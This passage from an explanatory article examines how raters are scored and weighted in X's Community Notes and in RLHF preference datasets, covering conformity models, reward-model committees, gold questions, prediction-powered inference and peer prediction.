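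Alimohammadi and colleagues interpret the changes as strategic conformity and describe it with a simple model. Suppose a rater privately judges a note's helpfulness to be r and expects the published verdict to be m. The rater reports a number a that makes the following cost as small as possible:

ρ(a − r)² + (1 − ρ)(a − m)²

The first part is the cost of misreporting one's own view, and the second is the expected cost of disagreeing with the verdict. Setting the derivative to zero gives the best report:

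a = ρr + (1 − ρ)m

If r is 0.9, m is 0.2 and ρ is 0.5, the rater reports 0.55. The researchers assume that ρ is smaller for controversial notes, where raters worry more about the verdict. With a ρ of 0.2, the same rater reports 0.34.

They then show that if everyone reports honestly, the model X fits to the reports recovers the true helpfulness of notes as the data grow, given certain conditions. If people shade their reports, at least some notes get the wrong score however much data there is. For a rater whose true viewpoint is f, the model's expected estimate of that viewpoint is wf + c(1 − w), where w is the average of ρ over the notes, with the most one-sided notes counting most, and c is a constant that reflects the pull of the expected verdict.

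Suppose the majority has positive viewpoints, w is 0.8 and c is 0.4. A rater with a viewpoint of −0.05 then gets an estimate of 0.04 and appears to have joined the majority. The same happens to every rater with a viewpoint between −0.1 and 0. The measured minority shrinks although nobody has changed their mind, which fits the fall from 41.6% to 36.2%.

### Growth, a new owner and other explanations

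The dates alone can't settle the question because too much else changed at the same time. On 6 October 2022, Twitter made notes visible to everyone in the United States, and in December it extended them to other countries. Elon Musk bought the company in late October, and according to *What do I think about Twitter X Community Notes*, the programme grew fastest around the time of the takeover. Alimohammadi and colleagues acknowledge that Twitter also relaxed its definition of a helpful note at about the time it introduced Rating Impact. The looser definition probably explains why helpful notes became more common on all topics.

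Growth alone could reduce the minority's share if more of the newcomers leaned towards the majority. Following the same 1,202 users avoids that problem, but the model estimates viewpoints from everyone's ratings together, so an influx of new people, notes and topics can still change what the single viewpoint number measures. Alignment could then predict the 1,202 users' ratings less well even if they rated exactly as before. The researchers' permutation test gives a p-value of 0.004 for the fall in correlation, so chance is an unlikely explanation, but the test can't identify the cause.

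Alimohammadi and colleagues' best evidence against growth as the explanation is a comparison between users who were active before October 2022 and users who joined in the following three months. Between October and January, the existing users' estimated viewpoints moved an average of 0.053 further towards the majority than the newcomers' did. Growth should affect both groups' estimates, so the difference suggests that the existing users changed how they rated. But 0.053 is small on a scale where most raters fall between −0.5 and 0.5. Both groups were also subject to the new rule throughout, so the argument depends on the assumption that existing users were still adjusting to the change while newcomers had nothing to adjust to.

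The growth of Community Notes could explain the rise in prediction error at least as well as conformity among raters. If raters were moving towards the expected verdict, a note's helpfulness score should predict their ratings better. Growth would make prediction harder by bringing in newcomers with short records and notes on unfamiliar topics.

Contributors seem to respond to changes in the rules. Mohammadi and colleagues cite research which found that after an earlier policy hid contributors' identities, they posted more often on Twitter and their posts became more neutral. This makes conformity more plausible, but other changes in autumn 2022 could also have affected how people rated. Some raters probably did respond as the workers in Prendergast's model do, but the data do not show how much of the drop from 0.792 to 0.525 was due to them.

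### Weighting raters by how predictable they are

Alimohammadi and colleagues propose judging raters by consistency instead of agreement. Their method has four steps:

1. Fit the usual model to all the ratings.
2. For each rating, calculate the residual, which is the actual rating minus the model's prediction for that rater and that note.
3. Average each rater's squared residuals and weight the rater by 1 divided by this average.
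4. Fit the model again with these weights.

The prediction accounts for the rater's viewpoint, so a person who regularly rejects notes that the majority likes can still have small residuals. An average squared residual of 0.1 gives a weight of 10 whether or not the rater usually agrees with the majority, while under the 66% rule the same dissenter could lose all influence.

The researchers tested the method on ratings from July 2023 to June 2024, predicting each week's ratings from the earlier ones. Its mean absolute error was on average 5.73% lower than the usual model's, and its median absolute error was 27.99% lower. Typical predictions therefore improved much more than the worst ones. The test measures how well the model predicts future ratings, not how well it identifies accurate notes.

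The paper also proves that these weights give the most precise estimates of helpfulness among all methods that weight raters in this model. The proof assumes that people report honestly, that their errors are independent, and that who rates what is random. But on X, people choose what to rate. In a sample of political posts, Nudo and colleagues found that raters kept returning to the same authors. Their fitted curve levels off at about 430 authors per rater, compared with 970 if the ratings had been spread at random.

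The residuals still come from a model fitted to the same raters, so the method is still partly circular. It helps most when the viewpoint number captures the main division among raters. In the earlier example of five raters, the model could treat the three who share an error and the two who are right as holding two viewpoints, and both groups would keep their influence. But on X, the single viewpoint number probably represents politics. A doctor who notices medical errors that both political sides miss would have large residuals on those notes.

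The method can also reward raters for being predictable in an unhelpful way. Suppose the model predicts 0.8 for half of the notes and 0.2 for the rest, and viewpoint has no effect. A typical honest rater marks 80% of the first group helpful and 20% of the second. The doctor does the same, except on a tenth of the notes, where they always contradict the prediction and are right to do so. A third person marks every note helpful. The model fits this as leniency and raises its predictions for this person by 0.5, to 1.3 and 0.7.

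| Rater | Average squared residual | Weight |
|---|---|---|
| Typical honest rater | 0.16 | 6.3 |
| Doctor who corrects a shared error | 0.21 | 4.8 |
| Person who marks every note helpful | 0.09 | 11.1 |

The person who does not distinguish between notes gets more than twice the doctor's weight. Raters who consistently reject helpful notes would also look predictable once the model had learned their pattern, so the weighting may not prevent the kind of collapse that Truong and colleagues found.

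Memorisation causes a smaller problem. The first fit chooses two numbers for each rater, leniency and viewpoint, partly to match that rater's own ratings. If we ignore the penalties and assume the notes' scores are already known, this makes the average squared residual of someone with ten ratings about 20% too low and their weight 25% too high. Someone with four ratings gets twice the weight they should. Held-out predictions would correct this, but the doctor would still rank below the typical rater.

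How raters would respond to the new weights is also uncertain, and Alimohammadi and colleagues leave it as a separate question. Raters would no longer gain merely by matching the verdict, but they could gain by rating as the model expects someone with their viewpoint to rate. Suppose a conservative rater finds a note correcting a conservative politician convincing. If the model expects that rater to reject it, an honest rating of "helpful" produces a large residual and lowers the rater's weight. Community Notes relies on such ratings to find notes with support from both sides.

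## When disagreement is not error: screening raters of language-model answers

Notes on X mostly concern factual claims, so in principle a rater can be right or wrong about them. Comparing a chatbot's responses is often different. One response may be short and the other thorough, and which is better may depend only on what the reader wants. An agreement score cannot distinguish a rater who prefers the less popular response from one who read neither. Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues at OpenAI reported this problem in *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences* (2019). Their comparisons often had no clear right answer, especially when the two responses were similar, and low agreement made it harder to check the raters' work.

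### Two practices from 2022

*RLHF Deciphered* (2024), a survey of the field, lists two standard criteria for screening raters: how often they agree with one another and how often they agree with experts. Two projects from 2022 took opposite approaches to these criteria.

OpenAI screened the raters for InstructGPT, a predecessor of ChatGPT, with a four-part test described in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022). Candidates flagged sensitive text, ranked responses, wrote answers to delicate prompts, and said which topics or cultural groups they felt able to judge. For the first two parts, the researchers compared the candidates' labels with their own and used 75% agreement as a soft cut-off. They weighed all four parts subjectively and hired about 40 people.

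The researchers' labels did not depend on a reward model, so this scoring was not self-referential. But a high score showed only that a candidate shared the researchers' judgement, and Ouyang and colleagues acknowledge that the system was partly learning their own preferences. The cut-off was also demanding. In an earlier OpenAI project on summaries, researchers agreed with each other only 73% of the time, so a typical researcher would have just missed the cut-off on comparisons as hard as those.

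There is no sign that screening made the raters more consistent with one another. Those who passed the screening test agreed with each other 72.6% of the time, while a separate group hired without it agreed 77.3% of the time. The two groups may have judged different material, so the test did not necessarily lower agreement.

Anthropic chose not to screen raters by agreement. In *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Bai, Jones and colleagues (2022) started with the roughly 20 people who had supplied about 80% of the data and kept those whose conversations with the model were sophisticated and varied. They guessed that people who wrote well would also judge well, and hoped that a large, diverse dataset would be as useful as a smaller one with more checks. They also banned a few people whose work was very poor. They later found that researchers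 and crowdworkers agreed only about 63% of the time.

Some of that disagreement was probably noise. On about 320 comparisons, Anthropic's largest reward model agreed with the researchers slightly more often than the crowdworkers did, although it was trained to predict the crowdworkers' choices. The model had probably averaged out individual mistakes, as the classifier in MBEM does. It would average out individual tastes too, so this result does not show how much of the disagreement was error.

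The crowdworkers also shared at least one error. They often preferred responses containing web links that did not work, because Anthropic did not expect them to check many facts. An agreement filter would have penalised a worker who tried the links.

For a later dataset, HelpSteer2, NVIDIA filtered out comparisons instead of raters. Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Diverging Preferences*, note that its original public release left out the samples on which raters disagreed most. This removes the questions on which people differ, though it doesn't penalise anyone for dissenting.

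Gooding and Mansoor (2023), in *The Impact of Preference Agreement in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, tested how selecting training data by rater agreement affects a reward model. They drew four training sets of 2,000 from summary comparisons that several people had labelled: one with the highest agreement, one with the lowest, one with a balanced range and one chosen at random. The balanced set produced the most accurate reward model. The lowest-agreement set produced clearly the worst, which is a good reason not to treat every disputed label as valuable.

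The models also learned different things from the different sets. Gooding and Mansoor compared the models' scores with experts' ratings of news summaries, using a rank correlation that is 1 when the two rankings match and 0 when they are unrelated. For factual consistency, the best high-agreement model reached 0.75 and the best balanced-range model only 0.35. For relevance, the best high-agreement model reached 0.51 and the best balanced-range model 0.74. Raters probably find it easier to agree that a summary contains a false statement than to agree on what it should include. Selecting for agreement can therefore change which qualities the reward model favors, even if every label is sincere.

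### A committee of reward models

Yeh, Tao and colleagues (2024), in *How Reliable Is Human Feedback For Aligning Large Language Models?*, used other reward models to judge the labels in HH-RLHF, the public dataset from Anthropic's project. They took eight of the best performers on RewardBench, which tests whether reward models can identify the better of two responses. For each comparison, they counted how many of the eight preferred the response that the original rater had chosen:

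| Models that agreed with the rater | Helpfulness labels | Harmlessness labels | All labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 6.8% | 8.0% | 7.1% |
| 1 to 3 | 14.2% | 30.9% | 18.7% |
| 4 to 7 | 36.6% | 38.7% | 37.2% |
| All 8 | 42.4% | 22.3% | 37.1% |

Fewer than half of the models supported 25.8% of the labels, which Yeh and colleagues take as a sign of serious unreliability.

They chose outside models to avoid errors learned from the labels under test, but the committee was not fully independent of those labels. The paper's appendix lists Anthropic's data as training data for five of the eight models. It lists no training data for a sixth, which matched Anthropic's labels most often. The overlap probably made the committee agree with more labels, so it does not explain the 25.8%. But it could have concealed errors that many raters shared, since the models may have learned those errors too.

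The eight models' votes are also not independent. Seven of the models build on either Llama-3-8B or Mistral-7B, and six were trained on UltraFeedback's AI-generated preferences. If people have a taste that AI judges lack, a label that reflects it could lose all eight votes.

Yeh and colleagues then asked three people to judge 40 comparisons from each row of the table. These annotators could also answer that both responses were good or both were bad, and they explained their choices. The more models had supported the original label, the more often the annotators supported it too, so the committee was a reasonable general guide. The researchers then sorted the problem cases by cause:

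| Cause | Annotators overruled a label that no model supported | Annotators disagreed with each other |
|---|---|---|
| Clear mistake by the original rater | 64% | 2% |
| Question depends on personal taste | 6% | 28% |
| Different criteria for a good response | 6% | 29% |
| Same criteria, different thresholds | 6% | 37% |
| Both responses harmful | 9% | 0% |
| Both responses wrong or irrelevant | 9% | 4% |

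Some of the mistakes are clear. When a user asked what to buy a dog for Christmas, the original rater preferred a response that advised talking to the dog over one that suggested a bed and toys. The choice between two lists of things to do in San Diego was less clear-cut, because it depended mainly on whether the reader would enjoy Legoland or shopping.

These figures make the 25.8% look less alarming. Even if the annotators had overruled every label that no model supported, clear mistakes in that group would make up less than 5% of the dataset. The other groups must also contain some mistakes, but many of their disputed labels involve taste or a forced choice between two bad responses.

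The researchers used these findings to clean the dataset. They reversed every label that no model supported, dropped the harmlessness comparisons with one to three votes, and kept the rest. A language model trained on the cleaned data did at least as well as one trained on the original data on 77 of 100 prompts, with GPT-4o as the judge.

They also scored several ways of cleaning with a ninth reward model:

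| Training data | Average reward |
|---|---|
| Original labels | 5.30 |
| Cleaned as above | 7.32 |
| Every label with fewer than four votes reversed | 7.40 |
| 10% of labels removed, chosen by models trained on HH-RLHF | 5.80 |
| 10% of labels reversed, chosen by models trained on HH-RLHF | 5.41 |

The last two rows come closest to self-referential scoring. They used eight models trained on HH-RLHF to find the labels those models supported least, and changing those labels helped very little. The comparison is inexact because the methods changed different numbers of labels and the ninth reward model may score answers much as the committee does. Reversing every outvoted label scored slightly higher than the careful method, although it also overrules many people who merely had an unusual preference. The test measures a reward model's scores, so it cannot show whether overruling those people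 was a loss.

A committee can also be used only to select labels for rechecking, without overruling any rater. Yeh and colleagues suggest asking raters to recheck any label that conflicts with every model, which would be about 7% of the labels here. They also recommend letting raters answer that both responses are bad.

### Clear winners on split questions

HH-RLHF gives only one label per comparison, so Yeh and colleagues had to infer disagreement from models and a small follow-up. Zhang and colleagues studied two datasets in which several people judged each pair, MultiPref and the full version of HelpSteer2. They excluded cases where everyone reported a tie or only a slight preference. Raters still preferred different responses on 39% of the pairs in MultiPref and 24% in HelpSteer2.

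They then looked for causes in samples of these disagreements, allowing more than one cause per pair. Length or level of detail contributed to 38% of the disagreements in MultiPref and 44% in HelpSteer2. Prompts that had two reasonable readings contributed to 20% and 22%. Errors in the responses contributed to 14% and 24%, often because some raters missed the error or thought it less serious than others did. Most disagreement therefore seems to come from taste or unclear prompts, but a substantial minority involves something a careful rater could get right.

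Ideally, a reward model would give similar scores to two responses that divide people. The researchers trained one on the average of the raters' 1-to-5 helpfulness scores and measured the gap between its scores for the two responses. The gap averaged 1.57 when raters agreed on a winner and 0.86 when most called a tie. When some strongly preferred one response and others strongly preferred the other, it averaged 1.34, closer to the gap for agreement than to the gap for a tie.

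Training a Bradley–Terry model on every individual label, instead of the majority's choice, did not fix this. In MultiPref, it lowered the model's average confidence on pairs where raters agreed from 79% to 67%, but the model was no better at recognising split pairs. Zhang and colleagues measured this as the chance that the model gives closer scores to the two answers in a randomly chosen split pair than to those in a randomly chosen pair on which raters agreed. The result was 0.46 with majority labels and 0.44 with all labels, where guessing would give 0.5.

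Suppose ten raters judge pairs of responses. On 60% of the pairs, one response is plainly better and everyone chooses it. On the other 40%, the responses differ only in length. Five raters always choose the longer one and five the shorter one, so the labels on those pairs are split evenly, but the model happens to put the longer response slightly ahead, at 51%. If raters are scored by how often they choose the response the model puts ahead, those who choose longer responses score 100% and those who choose shorter ones score 60%. InstructGPT's 75% cut-off or the 66% rule of Community Notes, if applied to these scores, would remove all five raters who choose shorter responses.

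Reweighting reaches a similar result more gradually. If developers multiply each rater's weight by their agreement score after every round, the weighted support for longer responses changes like this:

| Rounds | Relative weight of a rater who likes short responses | Support for the longer response |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.00 | 50% |
| 1 | 0.60 | 62.5% |
| 2 | 0.36 | 74% |
| 3 | 0.22 | 82% |

If the model had started with the shorter response at 51%, the other five raters would have looked inaccurate. No rater made a mistake in either case. Accuracy is meaningful only on the 60% of pairs where one response is better, and all ten raters score 100% on those.

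Scoring raters by the model's probabilities instead of its preferred response would avoid this if the model gave close calls probabilities near 50%. At exactly 50%, both groups would score 80%. RE-PO relies on the same idea when it attributes disagreement to a close call. But Zhang and colleagues' results suggest that ordinary reward models often fail to identify close calls.

They therefore trained models that predict a range of likely ratings for each response instead of a single score. One version matched the ordinary model's accuracy at predicting preferences and raised the score for recognising split pairs to 0.62 in MultiPref. Another reached 0.65 in HelpSteer2, with slightly lower accuracy at predicting preferences. Both scores are better than chance but too low to be the only basis for deciding which disagreements should count against a rater.

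### What the raters are for

Whether the five outvoted raters are inaccurate depends on what the developer wanted from them. Coyne (2026), in *Three Models of RLHF Annotation*, distinguishes three possible roles. Raters may extend the developers' own judgement to cases the developers have no time to judge. They may provide evidence about something, either a fact or the views of a community. Or they may have authority of their own to decide how the system should behave, as representatives of the public. An accuracy score makes sense for some of these roles:

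| Role | Example | Does an accuracy score make sense? |
|---|---|---|
| Extending the developers' judgement | Should a chatbot sound excited or neutral? | Yes, measured against the developers' labels |
| Evidence about a fact | Is this medication dose correct? | Yes, measured against the facts |
| Evidence about a community's views | Is it offensive to repeat the offensive words in a song? | Only if raters are predicting what others think |
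| Authority | Should a chatbot answer a politically controversial question or decline? | No |

When raters judge answers on the developers' behalf, the developers can overrule any label they dislike. InstructGPT's screening fits this description, and Coyne classifies it that way. Agreement with a reward model is a poor substitute for the developers' own labels, because it may reflect a taste that most raters share and the developers do not. The developers can check for this by labelling a sample themselves.

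The agreement formula and its problem with shared errors apply fully to factual questions. Coyne places Anthropic's 2022 project in the evidence category because Anthropic let raters interpret "helpful" and "harmless" for themselves and hoped to benefit from the wisdom of the crowd.

Using raters to learn a community's views is more like taking a poll. If 70% of people find a phrase offensive, a representative group of 100 raters should include about 30 who do not. Removing those 30 would make the remaining raters agree perfectly but the poll less accurate. Raters can still be good or bad at predicting what most people think, but that is separate from what they think themselves.

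Coyne likens a group of raters with authority to a small legislature. Their decisions count because of whom they represent, so removing people who disagree with the developers or with each other undermines the reason for consulting them. But to have this role, the group must be random or representative, and the developers must accept its authority. Few groups of paid raters qualify, and the roughly 20 people who produced most of Anthropic's data could hardly stand in for the public. Retaining all the dissenting labels such a group produces does not amount to consulting the public.

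Coyne recommends separate procedures for different kinds of question. If rater weights worked this way, a poor record on medical facts would lower a person's influence on medical facts but not on tone. This would cost more, and developers would still have to decide how much each kind of question counts in the final system.

Clearer instructions would help too. InstructGPT's raters had to judge whether responses were "helpful, truthful, and harmless", and Coyne points out that they may not have known whether to apply company policy, community standards or their own. Two careful raters could then disagree because they were applying different standards.

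### Separating carelessness from difference

Careless labelling is still unacceptable. Someone who clicks at random expresses no preference, so the label is useless in all three roles. Random clicks can also make raters' preferences look more diverse than they are. Suppose 60 of 100 raters prefer response A and the other 40 click at random. About 80 labels will favour A and 20 will favour B. A developer who takes every label as sincere will conclude that a fifth of people prefer B, even though every sincere label favours A.

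Agreement with the model cannot reliably identify random clickers. In the example with ten raters, those who prefer short responses match the model 60% of the time, and a random clicker would match it 50% of the time. But the raters who prefer short responses would usually give the same answer if asked again, and all their disagreements with the model involve length. A random clicker would repeat an answer only half the time and would often miss the plainly better response.

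Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*, looked for this kind of inconsistency in PRISM, a dataset of people's ratings of chatbot responses. They found 44 cases in which someone had rated exactly the same exchange more than once, with scores at least 15 points apart on a 100-point scale. In 25 cases, they judged that the rater had no real opinion, as when one person gave a simple reply to "Hello" scores of 10, 50 and 100. In 14 cases, the rater seemed to have formed an opinion on the spot. For example, one person scored a neutral answer about whether Kanye West is a good role model at 87 and then at 54, and that answer could reasonably seem balanced or evasive. Four cases looked like errors such as careless reading, and one looked like a real but unsettled view. The researchers classified this small sample themselves, so the proportions are only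 a rough guide.

Each kind of inconsistency needs a different response. Ghafouri and colleagues would exclude or give less weight to answers that reflect no opinion, and improve the question when people form an opinion on the spot. They would keep stable disagreements and use methods that can represent more than one view. They found that inconsistency was common among raters who passed attention checks, and that personal characteristics such as demographics and ideology predicted it poorly, so developers cannot solve the problem by avoiding a particular type of rater.

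Filtering by consistency can also change the results. In PluriHarms, a dataset in which people rate how harmful prompts are, the more consistent half of raters scored prompts about 13 points higher on a 100-point scale than the less consistent half. Removing the most inconsistent raters changed the majority's verdict on 18.6% of prompts. The new verdicts may be better, but Ghafouri and colleagues did not test whether they produce a better reward model. The scale may also explain part of the difference in scores, since a rater who gives every prompt 100, the most harmful rating, is perfectly consistent.

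Consistency also cannot show whether raters understood the question the same way. If one person always takes "helpful" to mean informative and another always takes it to mean emotionally supportive, both will pass a repeat test. Ghafouri and colleagues suggest interviewing raters about how they interpret the criteria, or testing statistically whether the same question works differently for different groups.

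A rater's condition while working can also make their answers look more stable than they are. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk treat the recorded preference as an average over the states in which people worked. Suppose a rater chooses the more soothing of two responses 50% of the time when rested and 80% of the time under stress. If 60% of the labels come from stressful sessions, 68% of all labels will favor the soothing response. Repeating a question within one stressful session would probably not reveal the shift, so developers would have to repeat it on a different day or under different working conditions. They would also need records of workload, breaks and what the rater had recently read. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk note that available datasets usually lack this information and often do not identify raters reliably.

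## Ways to score raters that do not depend on the model's own errors

Developers can check a rater without using a reward model by repeating a question. They can also test raters on questions with known answers, use a few trusted labels to correct an agreement score, or compare raters with one another. If they can't do any of this for every rater, they can still limit how much a doubtful score changes a rater's weight.

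### Hidden test questions

Shejole and colleagues describe gold questions, whose answers the developer already knows, as the default way to check raters on many platforms. The reward model isn't used to mark raters' answers, so its errors cannot affect their scores.

A precise score takes many questions. To estimate a rater's accuracy a to within a margin m, with 95% confidence, a developer needs about

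n = 1.96² × a(1 − a) / m²

questions. For an accuracy of 70% and a margin of 5 points, n is 3.84 × 0.21 / 0.0025, or 323. If the rater also labels 1,000 ordinary items, the test takes up about a quarter of their work. A margin of 10 points takes only 81 questions, but then a developer could easily confuse a 70% rater with an 80% one. Every rater can answer the same questions, so the number of trusted answers need not grow with the number of raters.

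Catching random clickers takes far fewer questions if the answers are clear. Suppose a developer wants to pass at least 95% of careful raters and fail at least 95% of random clickers. If 99% of careful raters would choose the same response, five questions are enough. A careful rater gets all five right 95% of the time, and a random clicker does so 3% of the time. If only 60% of careful raters would choose the same response, the developer needs about 265 questions, because careful raters often choose the other response too.

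In *Incentivizing High-Quality Human Annotations with Golden Questions*, Liu, Cai and colleagues (2025) similarly recommend that gold questions for preference data have highly certain answers and look like ordinary questions. They base this on a model of a company that pays raters a bonus for passing a test. In their experiment with paid raters on the platform Prolific, such questions revealed raters' behaviour better than traditional attention checks, which tell the rater which answer to pick.

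Test questions need to look ordinary, or raters may recognise them. A rater who has seen leaked answers to half of the questions, and is right on 70% of the rest, scores 85%. A rater who can spot every test question can answer those carefully and the rest carelessly. Developers have to keep replacing the questions, so the method becomes more expensive.

A test limited to questions with certain answers can miss shared errors, because raters are unlikely to make the same mistake on the most clear-cut questions. In the earlier example, three of five raters make the same mistake on 20% of the items. If all the test questions come from the other 80%, all five raters score 100%. Liu, Cai and colleagues also use a reward model to construct their question set, which could reintroduce the model's errors. If the model is confidently wrong about a question and nobody checks the answer, raters who answer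 it correctly will be marked wrong. An expert can correct the answer, but this doesn't restore questions the model left out because its confidence was low.

### Trusted labels at the start and end of training

Choosing between a ranking and its mirror image takes much less evidence than measuring each rater. Chen, Bennett and colleagues (2013), in *Pairwise Ranking Aggregation in a Crowdsourced Setting*, show this with Crowd-BT, which gives each rater a probability of reporting the better item and estimates these probabilities together with the items' scores. The probabilities can all start at 1, or each can start at the share of gold pairs that the rater got right. The researchers simulated 100 raters who supplied 4,000 comparisons of 100 objects, and measured the share of pairs that each method ordered correctly:

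| Average accuracy of the raters | Plain Bradley–Terry | Crowd-BT, everyone starts at 1 | Crowd-BT, start from five gold pairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| 91% | 88.2% | 89.9% | 89.9% |
| 67% | 80.0% | 86.9% | 86.9% |
| 50% | 54.2% | 84.9% | 85.0% |
| 33% | 17.1% | 10.9% | 89.7% |
| 17% | 14.4% | 12.2% | 87.8% |

Five questions give a poor estimate of a single rater's accuracy, with a standard error of about 20 points. But the errors largely cancel across 100 raters, and the method needs only a roughly correct starting point. When most raters were reliable, the gold pairs added nothing. At an average accuracy of 50%, the usual starting point may have worked because the labels happened to be right more often than wrong, as plain Bradley–Terry's 54.2% suggests.

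These simulated raters were equally likely to be wrong on any pair, so any five pairs would be enough. As with the robots, detecting a bias that affects only some kinds of pair would take more trusted labels.

Chen and colleagues suggest that developers without an expert could build gold pairs from the data by taking pairs that more than ten raters have judged and on which at least 90% agree. The answers would still come only from the raters, so in the crowd with an average accuracy of 17%, most pairs with that much agreement would have the wrong answer.

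Other developers use trusted labels at the end of training. According to *Trust, Don't Trust, or Flip*, Czempin and colleagues (2025) estimate raters' expertise together with a neural reward model, then choose the saved version of the model that performs best on a trusted validation set. Shafayat and colleagues similarly used a small set of true answers to decide when to stop training. This method can only select from the versions that training produced, so if every version has learned the same mistake, none is a good choice. A low score would still warn the developer if the validation set includes the kind of items affected.

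### Correcting an agreement score

Trusted labels can also measure how misleading a rater's agreement score is. Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues (2023), in *Prediction-Powered Inference*, developed a method for scientists who have a few reliable measurements and many cheap predictions from a machine-learning model. Applied to a rater, it works like this:

1. Measure the rater's agreement with the model on a large set of items.
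2. On a small trusted set, measure both the rater's accuracy and their agreement with the model.
3. Add the difference between the two to the agreement on the large set.

Suppose a rater agrees with the model on 62% of 1,000 labels. On 100 trusted items, the rater matches the truth 75% of the time and the model 60% of the time. The agreement score was therefore 0.15 too low on the trusted items, and the corrected accuracy is

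0.62 + (0.75 − 0.60) = 0.77

The method does not require the rater's errors to be independent of the model's. In the first table of three raters, the one who shared errors with the model had an accuracy of 0.70 and an agreement of 0.78, so the correction would subtract 0.08 on average. Developers have to measure the correction separately for each rater, because raters differ in how many errors they share with the model.

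The margin of error at 95% confidence is

1.96 × √(v_d / n + v_f / N)

where n is the number of trusted items and N the number of other items. v_f is the variance of the agreement score on the large set, here 0.62 × 0.38 = 0.236. v_d is the variance of the difference between agreement and accuracy on the trusted items. With two possible labels, agreement and accuracy differ on an item exactly when the model is wrong. If the model is wrong on 20% of the trusted items, v_d is 0.20 − 0.15² = 0.178, and the margin is 0.088. The rater's accuracy is then probably between 0.68 and 0.86.

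The 100 trusted items alone would have given 0.75 with a margin of 0.085, so the 1,000 extra labels made the estimate slightly less precise. The extra labels would be more useful with a better model. If the rater is right 77% of the time, the model is right 95% of the time, and their errors are independent, the correction shrinks the margin from 0.082 to 0.051.

*PPI++* (2023) deals with inaccurate predictions by applying only part of the correction:

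estimate = accuracy on trusted items + λ × (agreement on the large set − agreement on trusted items)

The estimate uses only the trusted items when λ is 0 and is the same as before when λ is 1. The method picks λ from the data to make the estimate as precise as possible. In this example, the best value is about 0.47, which gives an accuracy of 0.76 with a margin of 0.070. Matching that precision with trusted items alone would take about 146 of them, so using the large set means the developer needs 46 fewer expert labels for this rater.

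Angelopoulos and colleagues make no assumption about how accurate the model is, but their basic method has two conditions that are easy to break here. First, the trusted items must come from the same distribution as the rest. If experts label only the easy items, the correction measures the model's error on easy items rather than on all items. Second, the model must be independent of both the trusted items and the rest, but a reward model has usually been trained on the rater's own labels.

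Suppose the model has memorised many of the 1,000 labels but did not train on the 100 trusted items. Memorisation raises its agreement with the 1,000 labels from 0.62 to 0.85, so the formula gives 0.85 + 0.15 = 1.00, a perfect score for a rater who is wrong about a quarter of the time. Developers can avoid this by using predictions from a model that trained on neither set.

Zrnic and Candès (2023), in *Cross-Prediction-Powered Inference*, cover the case where no independent model exists and the trusted labels must also train one. Their method splits the trusted labels into parts, trains a model on all but one part, measures its errors on that part, and repeats this for each part. They find it consistently more powerful than setting aside a fixed part of the trusted labels for training. The method would suit a developer who wants to train a separate judge, but a small trusted set may produce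 a poor one.

### Asking the same thing again

Consistency tests need no trusted labels, because the developer only has to know that two questions should get the same answer. Ghafouri and colleagues distinguish four kinds of test: repeating an item at a different time, rewording it, changing the order of the options, and comparing a rater's answers on different items that involve the same value.

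*How Humans Help LLMs* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2025) compares repeated questions with expert checks, and shows that repetition can need fewer checks when people's preferences differ. Suppose that 70% of careful people prefer response A in each pair. A careful rater and a careful expert then give the same answer 0.7² + 0.3² = 58% of the time, while a random clicker matches the expert 50% of the time. A test that passes 95% of careful raters and fails 95% of clickers would need about 420 expert checks, but only 13 repeated questions if careful raters repeat their own answers 90% of the time.

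Asking a rater to judge the same pair of responses twice doesn't catch every careless rater. Someone who always clicks the response on the left gives the same answer both times, so the developer also has to swap the order of the responses. A rater who remembers earlier answers can look more consistent than they are, which is a reason to leave time between the two judgments.

Raters can score a request very differently when it is reworded. Ghafouri and colleagues identified three pairs of prompts with the same meaning in PluriHarms, the dataset of harm ratings. Raters' two scores differed by more than 30 points out of 100 in 16.7% of cases. One rater gave 100 to a request for steps to override a nuclear reactor's safety controls, and 0 to a differently worded request for much the same thing. But someone has to decide whether two prompts are equivalent. The researchers first used a language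 model to find similar prompts, and four of the seven pairs it helped them find differed in meaning. A developer who relied on the model alone would have penalised raters for noticing those differences.

All five raters in the earlier example would pass these tests, because the three who share an error make it every time. Consistency is a good reason to keep a rater's labels in the data, but it doesn't show which of two consistent raters is right.

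Ghafouri and colleagues accept that testing every label would be expensive and suggest repeating a small subset. They leave open how much testing is enough to improve the data.

The number of checks needed also depends on how developers use the results. Liu, Wang and colleagues compare two pay schemes with an ideal in which the company sees the quality of a rater's work directly. When pay rises steadily with measured quality, the company's shortfall from that ideal shrinks in proportion to 1/n, where n is the number of checks. With a bonus for passing a threshold, it shrinks in proportion to 1/√(n log n). Quadrupling the checks cuts the shortfall to a quarter under the first scheme and to a little under half under the second. Both results assume that the checks measure quality, so raising pay steadily with consistency would reward the three mistaken raters too.

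### Comparing raters with one another

Peer prediction scores each rater's reports against those of other raters, using formulas designed to reward honesty. One early method, Bayesian truth serum, asks each person for their own answer and a prediction of everyone else's. Many later methods need only the answers, but assume that a rater's tasks are interchangeable and that what the rater learns on one task doesn't help predict what they will learn on the next. *Carrot and Stick* (2024) points out that comparisons do not fit this assumption, because if A beats B and B beats C, A will probably beat C.

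The paper's own mechanism makes use of this link. Suppose a rater compares responses A and B. A second rater compares A with another response, C, and a third compares B with C. If the first rater chose A, their score is

(1 if A beat C, otherwise 0) − (1 if B beat C, otherwise 0)

If the first rater chose B, the score has the opposite sign. A better response should beat C more often. If A beats C 73% of the time and B beats C 50% of the time, choosing A scores 0.23 on average and choosing B scores -0.23.

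Honesty is an equilibrium, meaning that no rater can gain by lying while the others are honest, if two conditions hold. The first is strong stochastic transitivity, which requires that if A beats B at least half the time and B beats C at least half the time, then A beats C at least as often as A beats B and at least as often as B beats C. The Bradley–Terry model satisfies this condition. The second is that raters treat their own impression as evidence of what others will see, so that a rater who finds A better than B expects A to do better than B against C.

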